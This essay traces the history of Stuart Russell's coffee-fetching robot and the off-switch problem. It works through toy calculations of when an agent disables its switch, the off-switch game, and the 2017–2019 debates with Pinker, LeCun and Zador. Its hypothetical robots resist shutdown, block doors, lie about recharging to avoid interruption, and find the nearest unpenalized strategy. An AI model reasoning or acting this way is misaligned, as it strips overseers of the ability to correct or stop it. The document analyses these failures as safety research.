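Russell was probably making the same argument before he used coffee to illustrate it. His slides for *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* are undated but quote an article from 2014. In them he lists "spontaneous malevolence" as a misconception and answers that one need assume only "competent decision making". Whatever a machine's goal, he adds, it is more likely to succeed if it continues to exist. His sample goals are calculating pi, making paper clips and curing cancer.

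In June 2015 he took part in a debate at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. CIO reported his warning that a superintelligent computer might prevent its creators from shutting it down. ITIF's summary, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), leaves out that warning but ends with a joke about Sarah Connor, the heroine of the *Terminator* films.

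The earliest dated version with coffee appears to be Russell's article in the June 2016 issue of *Scientific American*, although he may well have used it in talks earlier. He also used coffee to illustrate another problem in an undated essay for the website Edge, in which a domestic robot watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns that people value coffee. The *Scientific American* article has a similar passage a few paragraphs after the robot with the off switch, so Russell may have been reusing a favorite example.

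The line that people now quote, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", appears in the off-switch paper, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first posted in November 2016 and may have revised since. They credit the line to Russell's article and the underlying idea to Omohundro. The sentence isn't in Russell's article, where he wrote that a machine "cannot achieve its original purpose if it is dead" and then described the coffee errand.

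Coffee was a good choice because anyone might send a robot for it, and the job is over when the cup arrives. A robot that has to win as many chess games as possible, by comparison, already sounds a little obsessive.

### The errand in numbers

In an exchange reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell later claimed that it is "trivial" to turn the argument into a toy Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of step-by-step choice with states, actions, probabilities and rewards.

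A very small one is enough. The robot is either on its errand, switched off or back with the coffee. As in the earlier coffee example, delivered coffee is worth 1, anything else is worth 0 and only the switch can stop the robot, but the chance that somebody uses it is now 2%. If it sets out at once, its expected reward is

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98

The robot could instead disable the switch first and be certain of delivering the coffee. But that takes time, and late coffee is worth a little less. If the delay reduces the value by 1%, disabling the switch is worth 0.99 and the robot does it. If the delay reduces the value by 3%, disabling the switch is worth 0.97 and the robot leaves it alone. In this model, the robot disables the switch whenever the chance of an interruption is greater than the share of the value it would lose to the delay.

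None of these numbers represents hatred or fear, and the robot hasn't misunderstood its instructions. The calculation would give the same result even if the robot knew exactly why its owner wanted to switch it off and knew that the owner was right, because it only takes into account whether the coffee gets fetched.

In the debate, Russell made the stronger claim that a robot with a button that switches off the human will "necessarily" press it if the human has some chance, "however small", of switching the robot off. That is correct for the MDP he described, where pressing the button doesn't reduce the robot's reward. But if pressing it reduces the reward by 1% of the coffee's value, a robot facing a 0.5% chance of interruption will fetch the coffee without pressing it. So "however small" holds only when disabling the switch, or the human, reduces the reward by little or nothing.

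Yudkowsky (2016) made a similar point about a robot that has to fill a cauldron. The example is in *AI Alignment*, the slides for a talk he gave at Stanford a month before Russell's article. A 99.99% chance of a full cauldron is better than a 99.9% chance, so the robot always has a reason to do more. Here too, a penalty on further action of about a tenth of one percent of the value of a full cauldron would stop it.

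Longer jobs give a robot a far stronger reason to resist. Suppose it has to fetch a hundred cups, one per trip, and that switching it off at any point ends the whole job. With the same 2% risk on each trip, it can expect to deliver

0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 42.5 cups

If it disables the switch first, it will deliver all hundred. Disabling the switch would be worthwhile even if it used up half the value of the job. Omohundro's chess robot is in this position because its goal is to win as many games as it can. Russell's replacement of chess with a single cup of coffee made the conclusion more surprising but the robot's incentive much weaker.

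The word "dead" also makes the incentive look stronger than it may be, because people can switch a robot back on. If they do so half the time, and it then delivers coffee that is just as good, the risk to the errand falls from 2% to 1%. A robot that would lose 1% by disabling the switch then gains nothing by doing so.

### What the numbers take for granted

The model assumes a single fixed objective in which only coffee has value. Yudkowsky's slides show how much such an objective leaves out. His robot gets 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one, while the human's utility function also includes −10 if the workshop floods, −1,000 if somebody gets killed, +0.2 if the result is funny, and "a whole lot more". If designers gave the coffee robot the same −1,000 for a death, it would not kill anyone to remove a 2% risk, but it could still quietly disable its off switch unless they also penalized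 that.

One possible fix is to give the robot the same reward for shutting down on request as for finishing the job. Yudkowsky pointed out that the robot may then try to make its owner press the shutdown button. If each reward is 1 and the café is closed one day in ten, going for coffee has an expected reward of at most 0.9, while provoking the owner into pressing the button earns 1. A more careful fix balances the rewards so that the robot is indifferent to whether the button is pressed. The robot then behaves as though nobody will ever press the button, and has no reason to keep the button connected.

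The robot also has to know about the switch. If its model of the world doesn't include the switch, the robot can't foresee anyone using it and has no reason to disable it.

Finally, the robot has to be able to consider disabling the switch. A post on the blog Responsible Intelligent Systems, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), objects to Omohundro's argument because a chess program cannot do such things unless its search space includes them. This is true of ordinary chess programs. Russell agreed in his early 2020 podcast interview with Woodson, saying that they would never think of bribing the referee or hypnotizing the opponent because they are "too stupid", but he expected smarter programs to think of it. Omohundro had also limited his claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems. On this view, greater intelligence makes a machine dangerous, which contradicts the reading of the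 robot as a stupid machine.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell proposed fixing this by changing the machine's objective. In *Scientific American*, he wrote that its only purpose should be to realize human values, that it should start out uncertain what those values are, and that it should learn about them by observing people's choices.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this into a simple model, the off-switch game. The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its intended action and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off. The robot's goal is to get the best result for the human, but it doesn't know how good its intended action would be. Switching off has a value of 0 for the human.

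Suppose the robot is about to bring someone coffee. It thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the person badly wants the coffee, which would make the action worth +10 to them, and a 0.4 chance that it would wake them when they badly need sleep, which would make it worth −10. The person knows which is true, but the robot doesn't.

| What the robot does | If the action is good (chance 0.6) | If the action is bad (chance 0.4) | Expected value |
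|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is the best choice because the human allows a good action and stops a bad one. A robot that disabled its off switch and acted would lose 4 points by its own estimate.

The argument works even if the robot is very confident. With a 99% chance that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad. They compare this to a standard theorem that learning something for free before you decide can't make you worse off on average.

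The original coffee robot treats a hand reaching for its off switch as a hazard, like lightning, while the uncertain robot treats it as evidence that the robot is about to make a mistake. In Russell's September 2020 slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, the robot reasons that the human will switch it off only if it is doing something wrong. It doesn't know what counts as wrong, but it knows it doesn't want to do anything wrong, so it should let the human switch it off.

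### When the human errs or the robot is certain

The robot in the table trusts the human completely. Suppose instead that the human makes the wrong decision one time in five, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4

which is still better than the 2 points for acting at once. If the human is wrong two times in five, waiting and acting are equally good. If the human simply flips a coin, waiting is worth only 1, and the robot does better to bypass the switch.

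A more confident robot tolerates fewer human mistakes. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9, and waiting is worth less than that if the human errs more than 5% of the time. With these payoffs, the robot defers only to a human who is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is certain never expects to be wrong, so it defers only to a perfect human, and even then it gains nothing by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this last result for their game in general.

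Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. An incentive to ignore a human is therefore not always a fault, though most people would want someone other than the car to decide which humans it may ignore.

Real people make more mistakes when little is at stake. To allow for this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who lets an action of value *U* go ahead with probability

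1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

where β measures how unreliable the human is. At β = 5, the human wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 12% of the time, and an action worth only 1 about 45% of the time. If the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × *S* − |μ| × *P*

*S* is the average rate at which the human becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises, and *P* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains more from waiting when it is unsure of the action's value and the human's decision depends on that value, and less when it expects the human to overrule a guess it has good reason to trust.

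*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how designers have to balance the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is too sure of itself has less reason to defer to an irrational human, but one that is too unsure asks so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyzes a version in which the human first communicates a preference to the robot. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the human is fallible, uncertainty is necessary to keep the robot from disabling it, but may not always be enough.

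In the game, the robot can learn only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide. In the example above, it could earn the same 6 points without the human. They also leave out any drawback to disabling the switch, though such a drawback would make the robot more likely to keep it.

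A more basic limit is that the robot in the game already aims to do what is best for the human. Russell's principles describe what designers should try to build, but a trained system may end up with a different goal. A robot that had learned to pursue coffee for its own sake would have the same reasons to disable its switch as the original coffee-fetching robot. The remedy therefore helps less when a robot's goal comes from training than when designers specify it.

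### Exterminating, killing and tasering

The coffee argument works even if the robot does nothing more violent than disable its off switch. But in the robot's first dated appearance, in *Scientific American*, Russell wrote that it might go as far as "exterminating" people who got in its way. His slides from around 2014 don't include any killing, so he seems to have added the violence when he introduced the coffee example.

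In 2017 *Vanity Fair* published an interview in which Russell criticized Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, for saying that machines would have no self-preservation instinct. Russell called this view "simply and mathematically false", since a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. He said that if you threaten the robot on its way, "it's going to kill you", because it must act against every risk to the coffee. LeCun later quoted the passage in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*.

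That is too strong. In the calculation above, the robot accepts a 2% risk to the coffee when removing that risk would lower its reward by 3%. Killing someone would probably also lower the reward more than disabling a switch. If an attack removed the 2% risk but gave bystanders a 10% chance of destroying the robot before it reached the café, the robot's expected reward would fall from 0.98 to 0.90. The neuroscientist Tony Zador later cited the danger of retaliation when arguing against Russell. Murder is the best plan only if the robot can avoid retaliation and has no way to stay on that sacrifices less reward.

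By April 2017 the violence had become a joke in Russell's TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017). He showed the audience a robot from his laboratory with a big red off switch on its back. If it were sent to fetch coffee, he said, it would have to disable the switch, and would probably also use a Taser on any Starbucks customers "who might interfere with me". The audience laughed. According to the subtitles on VoiceTube, he also told them that if they remembered one thing, it should be that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

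The September 2020 slides shorten the joke to "And Taser all other Starbucks customers", dropping "who might interfere with me". Those words gave the robot's reason for using the Taser. Without them, it seems to attack people who are only waiting for their drinks.

Russell's versions did not become steadily more violent. The version with "exterminating" came first, and the Taser in a later one is meant to leave its victim alive. The off-switch paper has no attack, and in the 2020 podcast Russell said only that a machine with a fixed objective would never let people switch it off, because then it would fail. But the killing began with the people who made the argument, not with journalists. Omohundro had described a killer chess robot by 2013.

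The robot's hatred was added later. Russell always said the robot harmed people in order to fetch the coffee, and in *Scientific American* he specifically denied that its wish to preserve itself was innate. But a robot attacking a café full of people is much easier to remember than an explanation of instrumental goals. Someone who remembered only the attack would have to supply a motive, and could easily take one such as hatred from films.

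Russell also gave the stupidity reading some encouragement. In the Edge essay he wrote that a paperclip machine might invent "incredible technologies" but that its decisions would be "just plain dumb". He meant that a machine can be better at making decisions without making decisions that ordinary people would judge to be better. The distinction is useful, but "dumb" is a confusing word for a machine that can outwit everyone on Earth.

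## The critics' replies, 2017 to 2019: no machine would be so evil, and no maker so stupid

Between 2017 and 2019, several well-known scientists and writers publicly objected to the idea that a capable machine might do enormous harm by accident. Some said only a machine with a lust for power would behave that way. Others said it would take a very stupid machine or very stupid engineers. Bostrom and Russell had ruled out most of these explanations from the start, so much of the criticism applies only to retellings of their stories. But parts of it also apply to the originals, and some of LeCun's objections to the coffee robot are correct.

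### Wanting without feeling

In March 2017 Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, retold the paperclip story in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. In his version, people design an AI to make paperclips, and when it runs out of raw materials it uses any atoms within reach, including ours. He doubted that such a long chain of events would ever happen, and he expected slow progress to leave time to build in checks. He also objected to the word "want", arguing that a computer that wants to turn the world into paperclips must have emotions. He quoted the science writer Michael Chorost, who thought that an AI that wanted anything would live in a world of rewards and punishments, "including punishments from us for behaving badly".

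That October, Torres (2017) answered a similar article by Shermer in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*. Torres pointed out that a word processor corrects spelling without emotions, that a heat-seeking missile needs none to hit its target, and that builders who destroy an ant colony to put up houses don't hate the ants. These examples settle the objection to the word "want", which in the paperclip story means only that the machine picks whatever leads to more paperclips. But Torres added that a paperclip-making superintelligence "will simply do what it's told", which put a person giving orders back into the story.

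Chorost's remark is better than the use Shermer made of it. A machine with a goal has something to lose, so people can deter it. If they will cut off a paperclip machine's supply of wire whenever it misbehaves, it has a reason to behave. It also has a reason to make sure they can't cut off the wire, and which reason is stronger depends on how powerful the machine is.

### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

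The psychologist Steven Pinker made a fuller case against expecting machines to be malicious in his book *Enlightenment Now*, part of which appeared as Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018). He argued that people who fear a robot uprising confuse intelligence with motivation. Humans have both intelligence and a taste for dominating rivals because the two evolved together through natural selection, which is competitive. A designed machine could be as obliging as the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

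Zador and LeCun made much the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which *Scientific American* published on its blog network in 2019. They wrote that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans mostly live alone. In both species the males are the ones who fight over mates, which suggested to the two writers that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They also argued that AI systems never went through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct.

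All of this agrees with the orthogonality thesis. Pinker acknowledged as much in a conversation with Russell, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), where he called the thesis a "fancy-schmancy" way of referring to the philosopher David Hume's distinction between our goals and our intelligence. The critics used the comforting part of the thesis, that intelligence won't make a machine cruel, but not the part that it won't make a machine kind either.

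Zador and LeCun's article uses Skynet and HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as its examples and does not mention the coffee robot. Evolution can produce something that protects itself, but a machine that never evolved could still protect itself in order to finish an errand. Zador and LeCun also credited the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being, with understanding that people can choose a machine's goals. But Asimov wrote stories about robots that misinterpret his laws, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) recalled in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*.

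Russell's reply to this criticism was not entirely helpful. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he quoted Pinker and LeCun and answered that the machine "is going to have those emotions anyway", as subgoals of whatever objective people give it. He had put "emotions" in quotation marks a sentence earlier, and he went on to explain that death isn't bad in itself for a machine. His point was correct, but he had spent years explaining that the robot needed no emotions, and a hasty reader would now conclude that it had some.

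In the 2020 conversation Pinker also answered the survival argument. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because evolution has programmed it to protect the colony and not itself. He concluded that an intelligent system need not preserve itself "at all costs".

The iPhone is a weak example, since it doesn't choose among plans and has no information about toilets. The bee is a good example, but it fits Omohundro's and Russell's reasoning quite well. A bee that died on its way to the intruder would fail to defend the colony, so it needs to stay alive until it stings. Likewise, a machine that protects itself only to achieve a goal should sacrifice itself when that serves the goal better. The bee does refute the exaggerated version of that reasoning, which Russell came close to in *Vanity Fair* when he said that the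 robot must counter any risk to the coffee.

### A genius that misunderstands

Pinker argued that the paperclip story is self-refuting. In *Popular Science* he grouped it with others, such as one about an AI that floods a town while keeping the water behind a dam at a certain level. He thought these stories all required people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI yet "so moronic" that they would put it in charge of everything before trying it out. In his view, they also required an AI clever enough to rewire brains yet so "imbecilic" that it caused havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

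The critics' insults rest on a serious claim about what intelligence is. Pinker wrote that weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, not extras that an engineer might forget to install. Only in a television comedy, he wrote, does a robot respond to "Kill the light" by pulling out a pistol. He argued that a machine without these abilities could hardly outwit humanity.

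This is a very good argument against a machine that takes over the world because it can't follow an instruction, but Bostrom's machine can follow the instruction. In a divorce, the other side's lawyer may understand what you want better than your friends do, and will use that understanding to get the house for your spouse. Explaining your wishes more clearly would only help the other side. To make the lawyer work for you, you would have to change whose interests the lawyer serves.

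Pinker confuses lacking a goal with misunderstanding one. In his summary of the dam story, the AI floods the town "not caring about the people who drowned", which describes a machine with no goal of keeping people alive. A few sentences later he blames the disasters on misunderstanding, although the AI in the dam story hasn't misunderstood anything.

Pinker also described, as one more blunder, an AI that learns about happiness from pictures of smiling faces and then fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. The trainers wanted happiness, but the system learned a different goal from the pictures. This is closer to a learned goal than to a badly worded order, and a machine with that goal could know perfectly well what its trainers had meant.

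His remark about conflicting goals has a similar limit, because a machine can only weigh the goals it has. The dam's controller might superbly balance the water level against electricity output and turbine wear and still give no weight to the town. Pinker put the point more strongly to Russell, saying that a "super-optimizer" with a single goal would be "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell had already objected that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would wish.

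Pinker's argument against the malicious machine leaves him in some difficulty here. He argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If so, a machine could be brilliant without wanting what its owner meant, and it could want only paperclips. He can fairly say that the ability to balance goals is a skill and not a goal, but then we couldn't tell from that skill which goals a machine will be balancing.

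Mitchell avoids the difficulty by denying that anyone could separate general intelligence from human values. In her view, human intelligence is a tightly integrated system in which reasoning can't easily be separated from emotions, desires and a sense of self. Some of what we call irrational bias may even be what makes us generally intelligent. A machine with this kind of intelligence would develop its objectives along with its other qualities by living among people, and its common sense and social judgment would restrain how it pursued them. She qualifies the argument with the words "I can't prove it, but I believe".

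This is the most consistent form of the objection, because it rejects the orthogonality thesis for the relevant kind of machine without assuming it elsewhere. It is also a prediction about how machines will turn out, and the evidence from people only partly supports it, since some people who grow up in human society become socially skilled and quite ruthless. Mitchell's picture also contains a goal that nobody chose. If objectives develop and engineers can't simply insert them, the story no longer involves a foolish order, but nobody can guarantee that the machine will develop the objective people hoped for.

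She was replying to Russell's example of a climate control system that "believes the solution is to reduce the human population to zero". "Believes" was a poor choice, since it sounds as though the machine has made a mistake. If its only objective is less carbon dioxide, removing everyone might well work.

Russell stated the distinction better in his reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks thought that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing people. Russell agreed that it might well understand them, but said they would be "none of its concern" if its objective left them out.

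Mitchell later returned to the climate example in a public debate and called it a case of the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence", a phrase that Richard Loosemore seems to have coined by 2012. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* probably gives the fairest verdict on it. Understanding what people want doesn't make a machine want it, but engineers may be able to use that understanding. Early writers assumed that an AI might improve so suddenly that its makers would have to fix its goal before it knew anything, so they couldn't use what it learned later. Neural networks learn more gradually, so engineers can stop the training when the system has a fair grasp of human values but is not yet dangerous, and direct its motivation at what it has learned.

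So Pinker and Mitchell were right that a machine's good understanding of people helps with safety, though it isn't enough by itself. According to the same post, such methods produce only a rough first match with human values, and it is uncertain whether the match would last as the system kept learning.

### The Facebook debate

LeCun posted "Don't Fear the Terminator" on Facebook in September 2019, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed. The commenter Elliot Olds began by saying that the people LeCun was criticizing weren't worried about instincts. Olds argued that an AI with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down because that would stop it from making money. Russell then said that the coffee robot in his toy model will "necessarily" press a button to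 switch off a human who might switch it off, and that it needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to do so.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, asked LeCun what he thought of this. LeCun said that he understood the argument but that it would be relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them moronic objectives without safeguards. While his article had been about what machines would want, his reply was mostly about what engineers would do, and it gave five reasons not to worry.

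He first argued that once the robot has brought the coffee, its "self-preservation instinct disappears" and you can turn it off. Apart from the word "instinct", this is right, and people who retell the story almost never mention it. If the robot earns 1 for a delivered cup and nothing afterwards, it has no reason to stay on after the delivery. A goal is therefore safer if the machine can really finish it. But that doesn't help anyone who tries to stop the robot on the way to the café, and Bostrom's machine kept finding things to check even though its goal was only 32 paperclips.

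LeCun then said that someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give such a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, which penalize bad behavior. He said they would also have to be rather incompetent not to include a way to add new terms later, as education and laws do for people.

A robot may anticipate that engineers will add terms to its objective later, and act to prevent it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that its owner will change the order to tea while the robot is on its way. If the robot counts only coffee, its expected score is 0.98 if it allows the change and 0.99 if it spends a little time preventing it. This is the same calculation it made about the off switch. LeCun pointed out that engineers can edit a machine's objective directly, whereas parents and legislators have to influence people from the outside. That is an advantage, but engineers keep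 it only while the machine can't, or won't, stop them from making the edit.

He added that any machine is a physical object that people can attack, much as a virus with no intelligence can kill a person. He also said that a second machine, built solely to neutralize "an evil super-intelligent machine", would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones. Machines are indeed vulnerable to attack, which gives a robot good reason to avoid conflict. The second machine is less reassuring, because it would need its own objective, which its designers could also get wrong. The word "evil" is also odd here, since he was replying to someone who had just described a robot without hatred.

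Zador questioned whether killing the human was the robot's best way to avoid being switched off, and thought that killing everyone would almost never be the best plan. People might retaliate, or build "protector robots" at least as well armed as the coffee robot. A robot too powerful to be threatened by retaliation would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch.

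In Russell's toy model, the robot had an incentive to press a button that switched off one human. LeCun wrote that the robot might kill you if you got in the way, and Zador then discussed "the genocide strategy". The claim grew through these two expert replies, with no journalist involved, which made it much easier to refute.

Russell replied that Zador was in effect denying that 2 + 2 is 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. In the model as Russell had defined it, pressing the button was the best plan. Zador compared this to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with *X* = 642 and *Y* = −638, which is a solution but hardly a natural one. Both were right, since Russell was talking about his model and Zador about the world. Zador's doubt is a strong objection to the claim that the robot must kill, but a weak one to the claim that it has a reason to resist shutdown, because putting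 a force field around the switch is also a way of resisting. Russell noticed this and said it was one of the things he wanted to avoid.

LeCun compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to build one. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, agreed that it would be odd to build a robot able to kill people without teaching it that coffee isn't worth a life, though she called the general problem a research challenge. Richard Mallah said there were too many such caveats to write them all down, and that companies had strong incentives to sell systems before they were safe enough.

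Russell answered that people build machines with the wrong objectives "all the time". One of his examples was social media software that chooses posts to maximize clickthrough, the rate at which users click on what they see.

Bengio then summed up. LeCun and Zador thought that people would be stupid to give machines an instinct for dominance or to leave out protective rules. Russell replied that dangerous behavior could arise without such an instinct, from an objective that didn't quite match human values, and he feared that the rules would always leave a gap for a powerful machine to exploit. Bengio suspected that a 99.9% chance of solving the problem would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. He also worried that someone might unleash a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed, however good the remedies were.

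His summary is more useful than most of the exchange it describes because it shifts the question from whether anybody is evil or stupid to how much risk to accept. A one in a thousand chance of failure is excellent for a coffee machine, but many people would want a lower risk for something that could end human history.

LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximizing clickthroughs several years before, and had stopped using time spent in the app about two years before. Russell replied that this supported his point. Facebook had stopped maximizing clickthroughs because that was the wrong objective, so capable people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun found the episode "unremarkable", saying that people correct bad side effects when they appear.

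After the clickthrough example, nobody could reasonably say that only idiots would give a powerful system a bad objective. But the example also supports LeCun, because Facebook noticed the problem and changed the objective, and the software did nothing to prevent this. The software had no way of taking into account the engineers who might reprogram it, so the example is no evidence that machines resist having their objectives changed.

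Russell changed the exchange when he retold it to Pinker the following year. In his retelling, he asks why Facebook stopped using clickthrough, and LeCun answers, "Oh, because it was the incorrect objective." In the written debate, Russell asked the question and gave that answer himself.

LeCun also claimed that threats to humanity's existence "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Fossil fuel companies pursued profit and outmaneuvered the people who tried to stop them, but nobody intended to endanger civilization. Pinker later preferred a simpler explanation, that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. The harm is a side effect in both explanations, which is enough to answer LeCun's claim.

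Toward the end, LeCun listed what everyone might agree on. Nobody can foresee all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objectives, and must do so whenever bad effects appear. They should also have an easy way to teach it the finer points, as they do with children. LeCun doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had an objective nobody could change. Bengio replied that the more powerful a system is, the more harm its mistakes do and the less time people have to correct them.

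### A penalty on the switch

LeCun's safeguard terms are the strongest part of his case, and he was right to the extent that a penalty can stop the coffee robot from disabling its off switch. In the earlier calculation, the robot's expected value was 0.98 if it left the switch alone and 0.99 if it spent a moment disabling it. If its designers subtract 0.05 for disabling the switch, the value of doing so falls to 0.94, and the robot leaves it alone. Any penalty above 0.01 would have the same effect.

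But suppose the robot can also wedge the kitchen door shut behind it, so that nobody can reach the switch in time. This takes as long as disabling the switch and makes the robot just as certain to get the coffee. The designers didn't think to penalize blocking the door, so the plan is worth 0.99.

| What the robot does | Without a penalty | With a penalty of 0.05 on disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|
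| Sets out at once | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Disables the switch first | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Wedges the door first | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If the designers add a penalty for wedging doors, the robot might instead tell its owner that it is only going to recharge. This lie is also worth 0.99 if it takes no longer. In both cases, the robot understands the rule about the switch and follows it exactly.

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, describes the general pattern. When people add a penalty meant to exclude an AI's best plan, the AI's next choice is a very similar plan that just escapes the penalty. Companies do this when a legislature bans a profitable practice and they find the nearest legal one.

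The entry also says to expect it only when the AI is searching for whatever achieves its goal, the world it acts in offers more options than its designers can list, and the AI lacks a complete account of what people value. In tic-tac-toe, the designers could forbid the center square and be certain that no other square was also a center. A robot that could only roll along a corridor and lift a cup might be almost as easy to make safe, but one that can use doors and talk to people is much harder.

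A broader rule, such as a penalty on anything that makes the robot harder to switch off, would also penalize walking briskly, since that gives people less time to catch it. The designers would have to specify which ways of avoiding interruption are acceptable. That depends on what people consider reasonable, which the designers had hoped not to have to spell out.

Pinker complained to Russell that the scare stories always give the machine a single goal, when even a car's designers provide brakes, a steering wheel and a muffler. The robot with the penalty already has two goals, coffee and an intact switch, and it still wedges the door. Russell answered more generally that any list of goals amounts to a single ranking of possible futures, and that the list will leave something out. For example, nobody includes the color of the sky, because nobody expects it to change, but many people would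 be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes.

The size of a penalty matters as well as its scope. LeCun argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones. He has a point for a single coffee, since disabling the switch would gain the robot only 0.01. But a robot with a hundred cups to fetch could expect to deliver only about 42.5 of them if it left the switch alone. If it lost 1% of the job by disabling the switch, it would deliver 99. A penalty of 0.05 would not change that choice, and the designers would need one worth more than 56 cups. They could choose an enormous penalty, which would protect the switch but do nothing about the door.

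LeCun's proposal to train part of a machine's objective instead of writing it all out is more promising. A robot that had seen its owner object to the disabled switch and the wedged door might infer that it shouldn't lie about recharging. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* treats as one of the big open questions whether an AI could learn from enough examples the further restrictions people would want, without learning to manipulate the people who supply the examples.

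### Testing and the record of engineering

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker also argued that rich societies have become obsessed with safety, an answer that doesn't depend on anybody listing every danger in advance. Engineers and governments learned from accident statistics, and rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents fell by more than 95% from their peaks in the first half of the 20th century. In Pinker's view, writers who imagine engineers suddenly handing control of the physical world to an untested machine ignore this history.

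This is a better argument than the one about morons because it makes no claim about what a superintelligence would be like and rests on something that happened. Russell replied that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail, which is what he was doing. He added that the same culture had produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. His reply to Pinker mentioned Intel's Pentium chip, which had an arithmetic fault that extensive testing failed to find.

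The coffee robot suggests a further difficulty. If engineers test it in a laboratory where nobody ever reaches for the switch, it will behave perfectly, because it has no reason to stop anyone. The engineers would find the problem only if they knew to look for it. Societies learned from accident statistics because they survived the accidents. Learning from accidents should work well for household robots and most AI systems, but it cannot work for an accident that leaves nobody to learn from it, like the one in Bostrom's paperclip example.

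Testing does help with the smaller failures that might come first, and Russell relied on this himself. He told Pinker he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because people would probably get some early warnings and act on them. He and Pinker disagreed less about what was likely to happen than about the value of thought experiments.

### How often resistance pays

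Neither side in the Facebook debate tried to estimate how common the coffee robot's situation would be. Russell had one model in which acting against the human was the best plan, and Zador had some conditions under which it wasn't. A single case couldn't settle the matter, because the answer depends on the objective, on what the machine can do and on how people would respond. They would have needed to ask how many of the objectives that engineers might plausibly give a machine in something like the real world would be easier to achieve by keeping people from interfering. It is too strong to say that a machine would necessarily interfere with people in this way, and saying that nobody would be so stupid as to build one doesn't answer the question.

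They also switched between discussing the best plan for an objective and discussing what a real system would do. LeCun came nearest to separating the two when he objected that almost no AI system of 2019 was autonomous. Engineers trained a system to score well on an objective, and it then carried out its task without using the objective again. This was a fair description of the systems of the time, and it exposed a gap in Russell's model, in which the robot is given the objective of fetching coffee and works out the best way to achieve it. A trained system might never look for the best plan, or it might have picked up a different goal in training that calls for a different plan.

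## Yudkowsky's complaint and the change of name, 2018 to 2023

By early 2018 anyone with a browser could play the factory version of the paperclip story as a game. That February, on Harris's podcast, Harris asked Yudkowsky to summarize the example, and Yudkowsky used the question to complain about what had happened to it.

In the transcript that MIRI published, Yudkowsky began by recalling that he had been arguing against somebody who had asked what right people have to constrain minds smarter than their own, which will surely create something worthwhile even if we can't tell what. He sympathized strongly with the feeling but thought it rested on a factual mistake about what happens when you take "a random AI" and make it much bigger. He worried that it would end up with "a randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip.

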